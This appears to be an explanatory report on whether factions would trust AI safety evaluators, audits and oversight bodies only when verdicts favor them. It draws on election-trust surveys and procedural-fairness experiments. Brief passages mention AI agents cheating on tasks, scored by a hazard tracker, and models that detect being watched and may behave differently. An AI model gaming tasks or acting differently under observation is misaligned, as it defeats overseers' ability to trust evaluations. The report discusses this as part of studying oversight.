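# Outcome-dependent trust and public acceptance of AI oversight institutions

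## What AI oversight bodies decide and what it means to trust them

People tend to trust a procedure more when it gives them the result they wanted. Voters whose party has just won, for example, usually trust the count more than voters whose party has just lost. Political scientists and psychologists have studied this pattern for decades, mostly in elections, courts and workplaces. The same issue now arises with artificial intelligence, as governments, companies and independent groups have begun to judge whether particular AI systems are safe enough to release or keep in use. Such a judgment, whether published or binding, is a *safety verdict*. It can cost one group a great deal of money and give another what it campaigned for. If each group judges an oversight body by whether it likes the verdict, the body can do careful work and still lose the trust of everyone it disappoints.

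### Who judges AI systems today

Most judgments about whether an AI system is safe come from the company that built it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from one of the leading US developers, explains that test results inform whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards go with it. The guide acknowledges as a weakness that when the company calls a model safer than the last one, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. California now requires developers to make part of this work public. Since January 1, 2026, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*, a developer must post a report before it releases a new frontier model (one of the largest general-purpose systems), and large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe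 any outside tests. Companies that do not comply face a civil penalty (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), but the company still decides whether to release a model.

An *evaluator* is a public or private body that tests AI systems it did not build. Gray Swan, a security company, is a private evaluator whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models, with scores for such things as how often an AI agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs. No law or common standard sets the percentage at which a model becomes unfit for release, so readers have to judge for themselves whether 8.0% is too high.

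Other private evaluators work by arrangement with the developer. OpenAI describes three forms of outside testing: independent evaluations of risks such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before the assessors publish their findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on tests the companies produce or on assessors the companies select. This is slightly overstated, because governments also test models.

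In the United States that work falls to a small center in the Commerce Department, which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its current description of itself, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical-weapons risks. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The center reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and later added Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, which is now called the AI Security Institute. Neither body can forbid a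 release. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said that the science was still too young for an outside test to certify a system as "safe".

A separate federal process began in June 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The order may not be read as creating a mandatory license or preclearance. The director's decision therefore covers how capable a model is and leaves open whether it is safe to release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the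 White House had finalized the voluntary framework in August without publishing it.

How voluntary the government's testing program is in practice is debatable. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expects that the review windows and the trusted-partner tier could become something companies feel obliged to follow. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to the opposite risk, that major developers decline to take part and leave gaps. It also notes that the administration has required Anthropic, outside the testing program, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government may therefore have other ways to stop a model, even though the testing program cannot.

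The European Union comes closest to a binding "do not release" decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, part of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It may also request risk-reduction measures after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to back its requests with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Outsiders can prompt the process by filing complaints. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes one complaint channel open to any person or company and another for firms that build on someone else's model. The unit responsible for the evaluations has 36 staff, according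 to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

An *audit* is a check of a company's systems or conduct against a stated standard. From 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act and explains each deviation. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to two state offices. Failures such as skipping the audit or not reporting a serious incident carry penalties of up to $1 million for an initial violation and $3 million for each later one. Levi and colleagues mention no power to stop a release. Companies also partly set the standard themselves. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for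 Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies follow the safety frameworks they wrote. A developer with a dangerous model could therefore pass by following an undemanding framework. California chose a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", which takes effect in January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

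Most AI oversight bodies can measure, advise, publish or report, but few can compel. The losing side's attitude therefore matters more than it would in a court. A developer that has no respect for a voluntary evaluator can decline the next test, whereas a litigant has to pay damages regardless of their opinion of the judge. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that safety testing depends on companies working voluntarily with outside evaluators.

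### What one verdict would cost, and whom

Suppose a national testing center examines a new model and finds that it gives a beginner real help in making a dangerous pathogen. The center publishes its verdict that the model should not be released. At least six groups have a stake in this decision.

| Group | What it loses | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Revenue from the launch, its lead over rivals, some reputation | Protection from an accident that would carry its name |
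| Rival developers | Ease of mind, since their next model may face the same test | Time to catch up, and customers who will not wait |
| Customers | A product they had planned around | Less exposure to a harmful system |
| Safety campaigners | Little, unless the verdict provokes a backlash | The result they asked for, and a precedent |
| The party in power | Growth, industry support, a national lead in AI | Credit for protecting the public |
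| A foreign competitor | Market access, if other countries copy the test | Months in which the leading model is off the market |

A *faction* is a group that stands to gain or lose together from a verdict, such as a party, an industry, a campaign or a country. The table makes the factions look more clearly divided than they would be. For example, customers include both a hospital waiting for the model and a school worried about it. If the center had cleared the model, most of the entries would be reversed, and the campaigners would be the aggrieved side.

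There is evidence that the party in power has a stake in what evaluators decide. The Next Web reported that President Trump called off a signing ceremony in May 2026 because he feared that an earlier draft of the executive order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". That draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release, while the version he signed asks for a voluntary 30-day review. Expected results were therefore shaping the procedure before any evaluator had ruled on anything under the order. The American center's mission also gives it a national stake, since NIST assigns it both to assess "adversary" systems and to help secure US dominance of international standards. A Chinese developer that received a bad verdict from the center could reasonably suspect the motive, even if the tests were sound.

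### Six terms

*Outcome favorability* is how closely a decision matches what a person wanted beforehand. In the imagined case, it is high for a campaigner who had called for a delay and low for the developer's head of sales. A customer who had no opinion until the verdict and then welcomed it does not count as having had a favorable outcome.

*Procedural fairness* is how fair a person thinks the decision process was, not how the body actually ran it. Suppose the center gave the developer two weeks to answer the findings, but an engineer at the company never heard about this. She may call the process rigged and rate its procedural fairness low, even though the company had a chance to respond.

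*Trust* is willingness to rely on a body's judgment without checking it. A hospital manager trusts an evaluator if she buys an AI system it has cleared without running her own tests. *Trustworthiness* is whether the body deserves that reliance. If the evaluator's tests miss half the dangerous models, it is untrustworthy however many hospitals rely on it. Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, drew on the same distinction when she told Axios that the country had not put governance in place "to deserve the trust". When the public stops trusting a careless evaluator, it has learned something about the evaluator's work. A change in trust is a problem when it follows the verdict even though the quality of the work has stayed the same.

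*Decision acceptance* is willingness to accept a decision and comply with it. A developer that shelves its model, perhaps because it fears a fine, while telling reporters that the center botched the test shows acceptance with very little trust. *Legitimacy* is the belief that a body has the right to decide, even when it decides against you. A governing-party legislator might attack the verdict as wrong and still vote against a bill to let ministers overrule the center, because the legislator believes the decision belongs to the center. The AI Security Institute links legitimacy to independence and the absence of conflicts of interest. These are reasonable ways for an evaluator to earn legitimacy, but factions can disagree about whether a given evaluator is independent. It is also harder to say what right the losing side should recognize when the law expressly withholds the power to decide,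 as the American order does.

### Two senses of "judged by its outcome"

People can judge a verdict by whom it favors or by whether later events prove it right. The phrase "judged by its outcome" can mean either, so the two are easy to confuse.

Whether a decision favors a group affects that group's trust as soon as the decision is published. When the center publishes "do not release", the developer and the campaigners know which of them has won, but there is no new evidence about the model. If trust in the center falls at the company and rises among the campaigners the same afternoon, the most likely cause is whether each side won or lost.

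Outcomes take longer to appear, and a single outcome is poor evidence of whether a decision was sound. Suppose an evaluator clears fifty models, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious incident, and everyone agrees that 2% is tolerable. On average, one of the fifty will still cause an incident. Condemning that clearance because of the incident, when the decision was sound given what the evaluator knew, is *outcome bias*. A long record is better evidence, because an evaluator whose cleared models fail far more often than it predicted is doing something wrong.

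Events also expose mistaken approvals more readily than mistaken refusals. When an evaluator clears a model and the model does harm, everyone can see the error. When an evaluator blocks a model and the developer obeys, no harm follows, whether or not the model was dangerous. The campaigners can credit the verdict for the quiet year, while the developer can say there was never a danger. Neither has evidence against the other unless someone releases a similar model elsewhere. People therefore have more room to judge a "do not release" verdict by whether they liked it.

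### Why an election is only a partial model

Voters tend to trust elections when they win and doubt them when they lose. Factions with opposed stakes may judge AI evaluators, audits and safety verdicts the same way. If they do, it matters how large the effect is, what causes it, and whether any procedure can keep a verdict acceptable to the losing side.

Elections are well suited to testing whether trust in an institution depends on outcomes. People take sides in advance, everyone learns the result at about the same time, and pollsters can ask the same question before and after. If the rules stay the same when power changes hands, they are unlikely to explain a change in trust.

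Officials can check an election result by recounting the ballots while observers from each party watch, and an accurate count under the rules settles who won. A safety verdict, however, is a claim about whether a system is dangerous, and an evaluator can follow every rule and still get it wrong. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) argues that safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask what a test measured and which claims the measurement supports. Two competent people can agree on the score and disagree on the verdict. Evaluators must also work out how a model that detects it is being watched would behave in ordinary use, Axios reports.

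The losing side may also be unable to check how the decision was made. In the American cyber review the benchmark is secret, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. Unlike the supporters of a party that loses an election, most people affected by a safety verdict had no say in it. The losing party also knows roughly when the next election will come, whereas a developer that misses a launch may lose its chance in the market before any second test.

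These differences could have opposite effects on trust. An uncertain measurement gives a disappointed faction more to object to than a vote count does, which could make the loss of trust larger. But far fewer people have a settled side on AI than have a settled party, and people with no side do not lose when the verdict comes out, which could make the loss of trust smaller. Election surveys cannot show which effect is larger.

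## How trust in elections moves when the winner changes

The *winner-loser gap* is the difference in trust between people whose side won a vote and people whose side lost it. *Losers' consent* is the losing side's acceptance of the result as binding. In *Contingent Confidence* (2025), Clinton calls this acceptance critical to the peaceful transfer of power, drawing on *Losers' Consent* (2005) by Christopher Anderson and colleagues. Most surveys measure the gap, which can be wide even when losers consent, because a voter who distrusts the count may still obey the new government.

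### Measuring the gap

A single poll after an election cannot show that the result caused the gap in trust between the two sides, since they may have differed beforehand, so researchers ask the same question before and after. Kousser, Prather and colleagues, in *How Did Trust in Elections Change After the 2024 Presidential Contest?*, did this when Republican Donald Trump beat Democrat Kamala Harris. They surveyed 4,374 people on November 1–4 and another 4,905 on November 13–19, asking, "How confident are you that votes nationwide will be/were counted as voters intend?" The table gives the share who were "very" or "somewhat" confident.

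| Party | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 54% | 82% | +28 points |
| Democrats | 89% | 77% | −12 points |
| Independents | 65% | 73% | +8 points |

A *difference-in-differences* calculation subtracts one group's change from the other's. Here it gives 28 − (−12) = 40 points. The gap itself leads to the same answer: Republicans started 35 points below Democrats and finished 5 points above them. (Kousser and colleagues put the earlier gap at 32 points in their text, but the percentages in their table give 35.)

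Subtracting the Democrats' change from the Republicans' removes anything that moved both parties equally, such as relief at a calm election day. It assumes that the two parties would have moved by the same amount if nobody had learned the result. It also doesn't show how much of the total came from winners gaining trust and how much from losers losing it. Independents, whose trust rose 8 points, offer a rough benchmark. If their rise reflects how smoothly the vote went, then the result raised trust by 20 points among Republicans and lowered it by 20 among Democrats. Many independents lean toward a party, so this split is imprecise, but the raw changes of +28 and −12 may exaggerate the difference in how strongly the two sides reacted.

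Kousser and colleagues interviewed different people each time, so part of the change could come from who happened to answer. A *panel* avoids this problem by reinterviewing the same people. Clinton interviewed 6,000 registered voters in October and December 2024 and asked how likely they thought it was that votes across the United States had been counted accurately. He counted people as confident only if they chose "extremely likely" or "very likely". Among 1,200 Republicans, 37.5% became confident, 58.2% stayed in the same category and about 4% lost confidence. Among 1,493 Democrats, 17.5% lost confidence, 73.1% stayed in the same category and about 9% became confident.

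Clinton also ran surveys almost every day from mid-October to mid-December, with about 2,000 interviews a day around the election. Republican confidence jumped as soon as the television networks projected a Trump victory. New evidence about the counting could hardly have spread that fast. Confidence in the count in people's own states moved similarly, although states run their elections differently. Both findings suggest that voters were reacting to who had won. Clinton cautions that he cannot separate the effect of the result from the effect of what party leaders were saying about it.

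### The American reversal between 2020 and 2024

After Trump lost in 2020, only 22% of Republicans had confidence in the nationwide count, according to a poll by MIT's Election Data and Science Lab cited in NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026). After he won in 2024, more than 80% did. The two figures come from different pollsters who asked similar questions.

Two more surveys found the same shift in 2024. Good Authority's *Many Trump supporters now think U.S. elections are fair* (2025) uses the Cooperative Election Study, which followed 6,175 adults through the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections and asked whether they agreed that US elections are conducted fairly. Dartmouth's *Voters' Views of Their Own Party Shift After 2024 Election* reports results from the Polarization Research Lab, which surveyed 1,000 people a week.

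| Source | Measure | Republicans or Trump supporters | Democrats or Harris supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kousser and colleagues | Very or somewhat confident in the national count | 54% to 82% | 89% to 77% |
| Clinton | Accurate count extremely or very likely | Up 32 points | Down 12 points |
| Good Authority | Agree that US elections are fair | 28% to 55% | 82% to 74% |
| Dartmouth | Confidence in the outcome | 14% to 63% | 28% to 20% |

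The survey results differ on where the two sides ended up. In the first two surveys, the parties finished close together. In the Cooperative Election Study, Trump supporters were still 19 points behind. This may be because its question was about elections in general, while the others were about one vote count, and a single win may change a general opinion less.

The size of the shift also depends on whether we count all agreement or only strong agreement. Among Harris supporters, overall agreement that elections are fair fell by 8 points, but strong agreement fell by 14, from 51% to 37%. Among Trump supporters, most of the gain was in the share who somewhat agreed, which rose from 22% to 45%. Only 11% strongly agreed, even after their candidate had won.

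The Dartmouth figures show the most lopsided change and are the hardest to interpret. Dartmouth describes the measure only as confidence in the outcome of the election and does not give the question. Democrats started at 28%, less than a third of the 89% that Kousser and colleagues found in the same season, so the two surveys cannot have measured the same thing. The lab may have counted only the most confident answers. Before the vote, some respondents may also have taken "confidence in the outcome" to mean confidence that their own candidate would win. The figures are good evidence of the direction of change, but they don't reliably show how many people trusted the count.

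### Does trust depend only on who wins?

There is strong evidence that election results affect trust, but Sean Westwood, who directs the Polarization Research Lab, overstated their effect when he concluded from the lab's results that how people see democracy is "entirely dependent" on whether their party wins or loses. If nothing else mattered, losers in both parties would trust the count about equally. But 22% of Republicans trusted it after losing in 2020, compared with 77% of Democrats after losing in 2024. Clinton found a smaller gap, with about twice as many Democrats confident after their 2024 defeat as Republicans after theirs in 2020.

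Republicans' trust may have risen more in 2024 than Democrats' trust fell partly because it started low and had plenty of room to rise. Much of that low starting point dated from 2020, so the 28-point gain was partly a recovery from an earlier loss. The low start does not explain why Democrats' trust fell so little, since it started near the top and had a long way to fall. Clinton thinks the leaders' responses to defeat almost certainly explain why the two parties' voters reacted differently to losing. If he is right, an unwelcome result tends to lower trust, but how far it falls also depends on how leaders respond.

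Clinton also measured *affective polarization*, the difference between how warmly a person feels toward one party and toward the other. Confidence changed most among the most polarized partisans, rising for Republicans and falling for Democrats, although the effect was modest. In a separate survey of about 1,400 local officeholders and election officials, he found that confidence hardly changed among Democrats and roughly doubled among Republicans, as it had among Republican voters. Before the vote, Republican election officials were almost 30 points more confident than other local Republican officeholders. Running elections may give people reasons to trust them, or trusting people may be more likely to take the job, and Clinton's data are not enough to tell which. If experience is the cause, a developer's own testing staff might accept a bad safety verdict more readily than its sales staff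 would.

People whose side wins a later election may still not accept an earlier defeat. YouGov's *Half of Republicans say 2020 presidential election was rigged* (2026) found that this belief was still widespread in June 2026, nineteen months after Trump's second victory. Similarly, a faction could come to trust an evaluator that clears its next model and still insist that the first verdict was wrong.

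### The November 2026 midterms

The winning and losing parties switched again in the midterms, when Democrats won back the House and the Senate. NPR reports that 52% of Republicans in the University of California San Diego's post-election survey trusted that votes were counted accurately, about 30 points lower than after the 2024 election. Thad Kousser, who co-directs the university's election center, told NPR that swings of around 10 points in either direction would be closer to ideal.

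The 30 points cannot all be attributed to the defeat. UC San Diego's *Trust in Elections Declines across Party Lines Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 11,406 eligible voters that ended on January 12, ten months before the vote. Republican confidence had already fallen by 17 points since the 2024 election, even though the party held the White House and both houses of Congress. Democratic confidence had fallen by 13 points. If Republican trust then held steady until November, the defeat accounts for about 13 of the 30 points. Respondents in January were also judging a count that had not yet happened, which may have made them more doubtful.

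States United Democracy Center's *Survey*, which the advocacy group carried out with the polling company YouGov, gives a cleaner comparison because it interviewed the same 1,222 people on October 26–30 and November 7–16. The share of Democrats who were completely or fairly confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%. The two figures are not exact counterparts, but the winners, this time Democrats, seem to have moved more than the losers, as in 2024. Something peculiar to Republicans therefore cannot fully explain the 2024 pattern.

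AP's *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026) reported in October that 55% of Democratic voters were confident of an accurate count in the midterms, down from 75% in 2022. Many worried that the federal government would interfere at the polls, which, according to NPR, did not happen. Some of the 17-point rise may therefore be a sensible response to an election that went better than they had feared. A difference-in-differences calculation would wrongly count that relief as an effect of winning, because only Democrats had much to be relieved about.

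The same ambiguity could arise with a safety verdict. Suppose campaigners expect a national testing center to give in to industry, and it then blocks a model. They get the result they wanted and some evidence that the center is independent. If their trust then rose, it would be unclear which of the two had persuaded them.

Answers also depend on whether a survey asks about the whole country or the voter's own ballot. *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 10,247 adults from November 9–15. Among people who voted for Republican candidates, 81% were confident that their own vote was counted accurately, as were nearly all of those who voted for Democrats. The Republican figure is far above the 52% who trusted the count in the San Diego survey, although the two groups are not identical. People seem to doubt most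 what they don't see. Few of those affected by a safety verdict see any part of the testing, so most of them have no experience comparable to casting a ballot on which to base their trust.

### How quickly the gap appears

International research usually relies on a broader question about how satisfied people are with the way democracy works in their country. Someone can be dissatisfied with democracy and still trust the count, so the results are not interchangeable with the American ones.

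Bäckström (2025), in *Sore losers on election night?*, studied 21 European elections that happened to fall while interviewers for the European Social Survey were at work. Some respondents answered before they could know the result and others answered afterwards. His method, *regression discontinuity in time*, fits one line to the answers given before the result and another to those given after it, and measures the jump between the two lines at the cut-off. For winners and losers separately, he estimated:

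*yᵢ = α + β₁Dᵢ + β₂(Dᵢ × Daysᵢ) + Xᵢ′γ + εᵢ*

Here *yᵢ* is a person's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and *Dᵢ* is 1 if the person was interviewed after the result and 0 if before. *Daysᵢ* is the number of days between the interview and the result, *Xᵢ* stands for characteristics such as age and education, and *εᵢ* is whatever the model leaves out. The coefficient *β₁* is the jump in satisfaction at the result, and it measures the result's effect only if nothing else changed sharply at that moment and the people interviewed before and after were alike. The cut-off also has to be the day the outcome became certain. For Italy's 2006 election, which was decided by fewer than 25,000 votes, Bäckström used the day the Supreme Court confirmed the winner.

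He found no immediate drop in satisfaction among losers. Winners who were interested in politics became about 0.6 points more satisfied, but the rise among all winners was too small to distinguish from chance. When a government changed hands, supporters of the defeated government were at first still more satisfied than supporters of the new one, and a new gap took a few weeks to form.

This is very different from the overnight jump in the United States. The surveys asked different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Most of the European elections also took place in established democracies with proportional representation, where a defeat tends to have smaller consequences. Studies of reactions to safety verdicts would benefit from polling more than once, because a poll the next day could miss most of the effect.

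### The gap across democracies

The gap between winners' and losers' satisfaction with democracy rose from 5.5 to 10.3 points on a 100-point scale between 1995 and 2024, according to *The development of the winner-loser gap* (Dawson, 2026). Winners' satisfaction stayed fairly stable while losers' satisfaction declined. Dawson combined 1.24 million survey responses from 92 democracies, converted them to a common scale, estimated the gap for each year, and fitted a trend that gave more weight to years with more precise estimates. The gap is measured in points on a satisfaction scale, so it cannot be compared with the 40-point change in the *share* of Americans who trusted the count.

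The average hides large differences between countries. In the United Kingdom the gap grew because losers became less satisfied, and in Poland it grew because winners became more satisfied. In the United States it shrank slightly because both groups became less satisfied. Most of Dawson's surveys took place at arbitrary points between elections, so they measure the lasting gap better than the emotions of election week.

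Earlier studies, which Dawson reviews, found narrower gaps where the losing side keeps some influence. Proportional representation encourages parties to form coalitions and limits how far policy swings after an election. A legislature that can check the executive has a similar effect, as do strong democratic institutions generally, since courts and civil liberties protect people who did not vote for the government. Dawson tested whether declining democratic institutions could explain the growing gap, which widened by about 0.165 points a year. He attributes 0.045 of that, or 27% (plausible range 15% to 47%), to institutional decline within countries. The estimate is based on trends that moved together, not on an experiment, and most of the growth remains unexplained.

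Polarization's effect is harder to estimate. Dawson estimates that polarization accounts for 17% of the growth, but the range runs from −14% to 57%, so it may have contributed nothing. This can be consistent with Clinton's finding that the most polarized Americans changed their minds most, because Clinton compared individuals in the weeks around one election, whereas Dawson compared whole countries over decades, mostly outside election season. Strong feelings may make people react more strongly to a result at first without widening the gap that remains years later.

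How often governments change hands may also matter. The gap grew most in countries where they did so less often, although Dawson could not tell whether repeated defeat was the cause. His surveys questioned different people each year, and the losers in countries such as Hungary and Turkey were probably much the same voters throughout, while in the United States the two sides kept trading places. A developer that fails one test and passes the next would resemble an American party. Campaigners who see every model cleared would be closer to a permanent opposition, and Dawson's figures suggest that an evaluator should worry more about their trust.

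## Experiments that separate the procedure from the result

Election surveys show how trust changes when the result changes and the procedure stays the same, but they can't show whether a better procedure would have made the losers more willing to accept the result. To test that, researchers have to vary the procedure and the result separately. Psychologists have done this since the 1970s, mostly with decisions about one person, such as a pay rise or a court ruling.

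### The claim that fair process softens a loss

According to *procedural fairness theory*, people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the authority reached it fairly. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker started this line of research in 1975. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) explains that Thibaut and Walker distinguished between *process control*, the chance to present evidence before a decision, and *decision control*, a say in the decision itself. A developer has process control if it can submit its own test results to an evaluator, and would have decision control if it could veto the verdict.

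Thibaut and Walker thought that people value process control out of self-interest, because those who can present their case expect to do better in the long run and can accept one bad result. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later proposed *group-value theory*, in which fair treatment matters because it shows people that the authority respects them as members of the group. If self-interest is the reason, a hearing before an evaluator helps only when it might change this verdict or a later one. Group-value theory implies that a hearing could help even when the evidence is already overwhelming.

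Gerald Leventhal and colleagues added criteria that make a procedure seem fair, including consistency, accurate information and a way to correct mistakes. The classified benchmark in the American cyber review would do poorly on these criteria because outsiders cannot check it.

Many studies support the theory. Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova (2023), in *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system*, combined 69 samples with 50,814 respondents. They found a correlation of 0.428 between how fair people thought political procedures were and how favorably they viewed the institutions, officials or decisions involved, which means the two ratings share about 18% of their variation. Grimes (2006), in *Organizing consent*, surveyed the same people repeatedly during a large land-use dispute in Sweden and found that their views of the process affected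 both their trust in the authority and their willingness to accept the outcome.

Both findings are about how fair people *think* a procedure is. An evaluator can choose the arrangement, such as who sits on a panel or whether the developer gets a hearing, but it cannot directly control whether people see it as fair. People may also call a procedure fair because they liked the result. Few researchers had tested whether the arrangement itself affects acceptance. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 500 articles on the theory and found only 52 that varied the arrangement experimentally. Only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision.

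### The Swedish experiments

Esaiasson and colleagues tried to fill this gap with 27 main experiments and one more as a check. Eighteen of the main experiments used *vignettes*, short descriptions of an imaginary decision. In most of these, participants read that their municipality might ban religious symbols in schools and said whether they supported a ban. They then learned who had made the decision (local politicians, expert administrators or citizens in a referendum) and what it was. Anyone whose stated preference matched the decision counted as a winner.

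The other nine experiments took place in high school classes and involved real money. The researchers gave the classes about $290 each, on average, to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a joint celebration. After about twenty minutes of discussion, each class decided by a procedure the researchers had assigned at random.

Fifteen of the experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or elected representatives. The other twelve varied how a single type of procedure worked, for example whether the vote was secret or whether people could speak first. Afterwards every participant answered two questions on seven-point scales: "How fair do you think matters were when the decision was made?" and "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?"

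### Four paths to acceptance

Esaiasson and colleagues traced how the arrangement and the result each affect acceptance, using four paths:

- **A** runs from the actual arrangement to perceived fairness.
- **B** runs from perceived fairness to acceptance.
- **C** runs from the result to perceived fairness.
- **D** runs from the result straight to acceptance.

They also allowed for a leftover path, E, from the arrangement straight to acceptance. Procedural fairness theory predicts that E should be close to zero, because an arrangement should matter only if people notice that it is fair. In simplified form, the model consists of two equations:

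*Fairness = constant + A × Arrangement + C × Result*

*Acceptance = constant + B × Fairness + D × Result + E × Arrangement*

The total effect of the arrangement is A × B + E, and the total effect of the result is C × B + D.

In experiment 1, adults at Gothenburg's central station read about the ban on religious symbols. The arrangement was coded 1 if citizens decided by referendum and 0 if experts decided. The result was coded 1 if it matched what the participant wanted and 0 otherwise. The estimates were A = 0.285, B = 0.378, C = 0.196, D = 0.323 and E = −0.011.

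*Referendum instead of experts: 0.285 × 0.378 − 0.011 = 0.097*

*Favorable instead of unfavorable result: 0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323 = 0.397*

Getting the preferred result therefore raised acceptance about four times as much as holding a referendum did. If acceptance is coded from 0 to 1 like the other variables, as the size of the standard errors suggests, a favorable result raised it by about 2.4 steps on the seven-point scale and a referendum by about 0.6.

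The referendum raised perceived fairness more than a favorable result did (0.285 against 0.196). But only about 38% of a gain in perceived fairness carried over to acceptance, while the result also had a large effect of its own on acceptance through path D.

The two totals are more reliable than the split between the paths. Participants rated fairness and acceptance at almost the same time, so people who had decided to accept a decision may then have called it fair. Esaiasson and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the influence ran only from fairness to acceptance. If it also runs the other way, the true value of B is probably smaller, but the totals would hardly change.

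### How the 27 experiments compare

In the estimates Esaiasson and colleagues report, the simple average effect across the 27 experiments is 0.04 for the arrangement and 0.33 for the result, a ratio of more than seven to one. The exact ratio means little when one of the averages is so close to zero, but their description of the result's effect as "consistently about twice as strong" clearly understates the difference. Only three experiments come out near two to one. The result had a statistically significant effect in all 27 experiments, and the arrangement did in seven.

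| Experiment | What varied | Effect of the arrangement | Effect of a favorable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (adults, vignette) | Referendum or experts | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| 8 (classes, real money) | Direct vote or experts | −0.040 | 0.262 |
| 16 (classes, real money) | Experts decide, with or without hearing from the class | 0.015 | 0.177 |
| 18 (classes, real money) | Neutral or biased handling of a vote | 0.135 | 0.249 |
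| 21 (students, vignette) | Calm or spiteful debate before a vote | 0.056 | 0.436 |
| 28 (1,001 adults, vignette) | Referendum or local council | 0.024 | 0.416 |

The individual paths show why the arrangement had so little effect. On average, changing the arrangement moved perceived fairness by 0.12, while a favorable result moved it by 0.23, so people's ratings of the procedure depended about twice as much on whether they liked the result as on the procedure itself. Esaiasson and colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason toward a conclusion one already wants. Path B averaged 0.42, so the 0.12 gain in fairness raised acceptance by only about 0.05.

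Experiment 16 comes closest to testing an evaluator that consults people before it decides. Letting the class speak raised perceived fairness by 0.166 but acceptance by only 0.015. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 118 students. The true effect on acceptance could be as high as about 0.10, which would still be well below the estimated effect of the result.

Bias had the largest effect of any arrangement in the classes. In experiment 18, the experimenter sometimes sided with the option that had just lost and made the class vote again. Compared with this, the neutral procedure raised acceptance by 0.135, more than half the effect of a favorable result. An evaluator that reran a test until the model passed would be doing something similar, and people who saw this might well object.

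Whether experts or elected representatives made the decision rarely affected acceptance. The adults at the station were a partial exception. Compared with a referendum, they rated a decision by experts 0.285 lower for fairness and a decision by representatives only 0.093 lower, which implies that they saw representatives as fairer by about 0.19. The corresponding difference in acceptance was about 0.09, and smaller in most of the other groups. A ban on religious symbols is mainly a question of values, on which experts have no special authority. Experts may do better on a question such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Later experiments on how to design an agency test this more directly.

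The number of experiments makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 27 comparisons come from 12 rounds of data collection, and some share participants, so they are not 27 independent tests. Some of the classroom comparisons involved as few as six classes, which makes a small effect of procedure easy to miss. Experiment 28, run as a check, is more convincing on its own. It used a random sample of Swedish adults and the live political controversy over whether to ban begging, and the same pattern appeared. When the researchers reworded the questions, the effect of the arrangement fell from 0.024 to 0.004, while the effect of the result was 0.377.

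Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* similarly found, in two survey experiments on the general population, that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. Having influence over the decision generally made no difference.

### When fair process shrinks the effect of the result

An average effect could hide a larger benefit for the losing side. In a *process-outcome interaction*, the result matters less when the process is fair:

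*Reaction = constant + b × Result + c × Fairness + d × (Result × Fairness)*

The effect of a favorable result is then *b + d × Fairness*. If, to use invented numbers, *b* is 0.5 and *d* is −0.4, winners and losers differ by 0.5 when the process is completely unfair and by 0.1 when it is completely fair. The same equation implies that losers gain more from a fair process than winners do. This would help evaluators, because the losers are the people they need to persuade.

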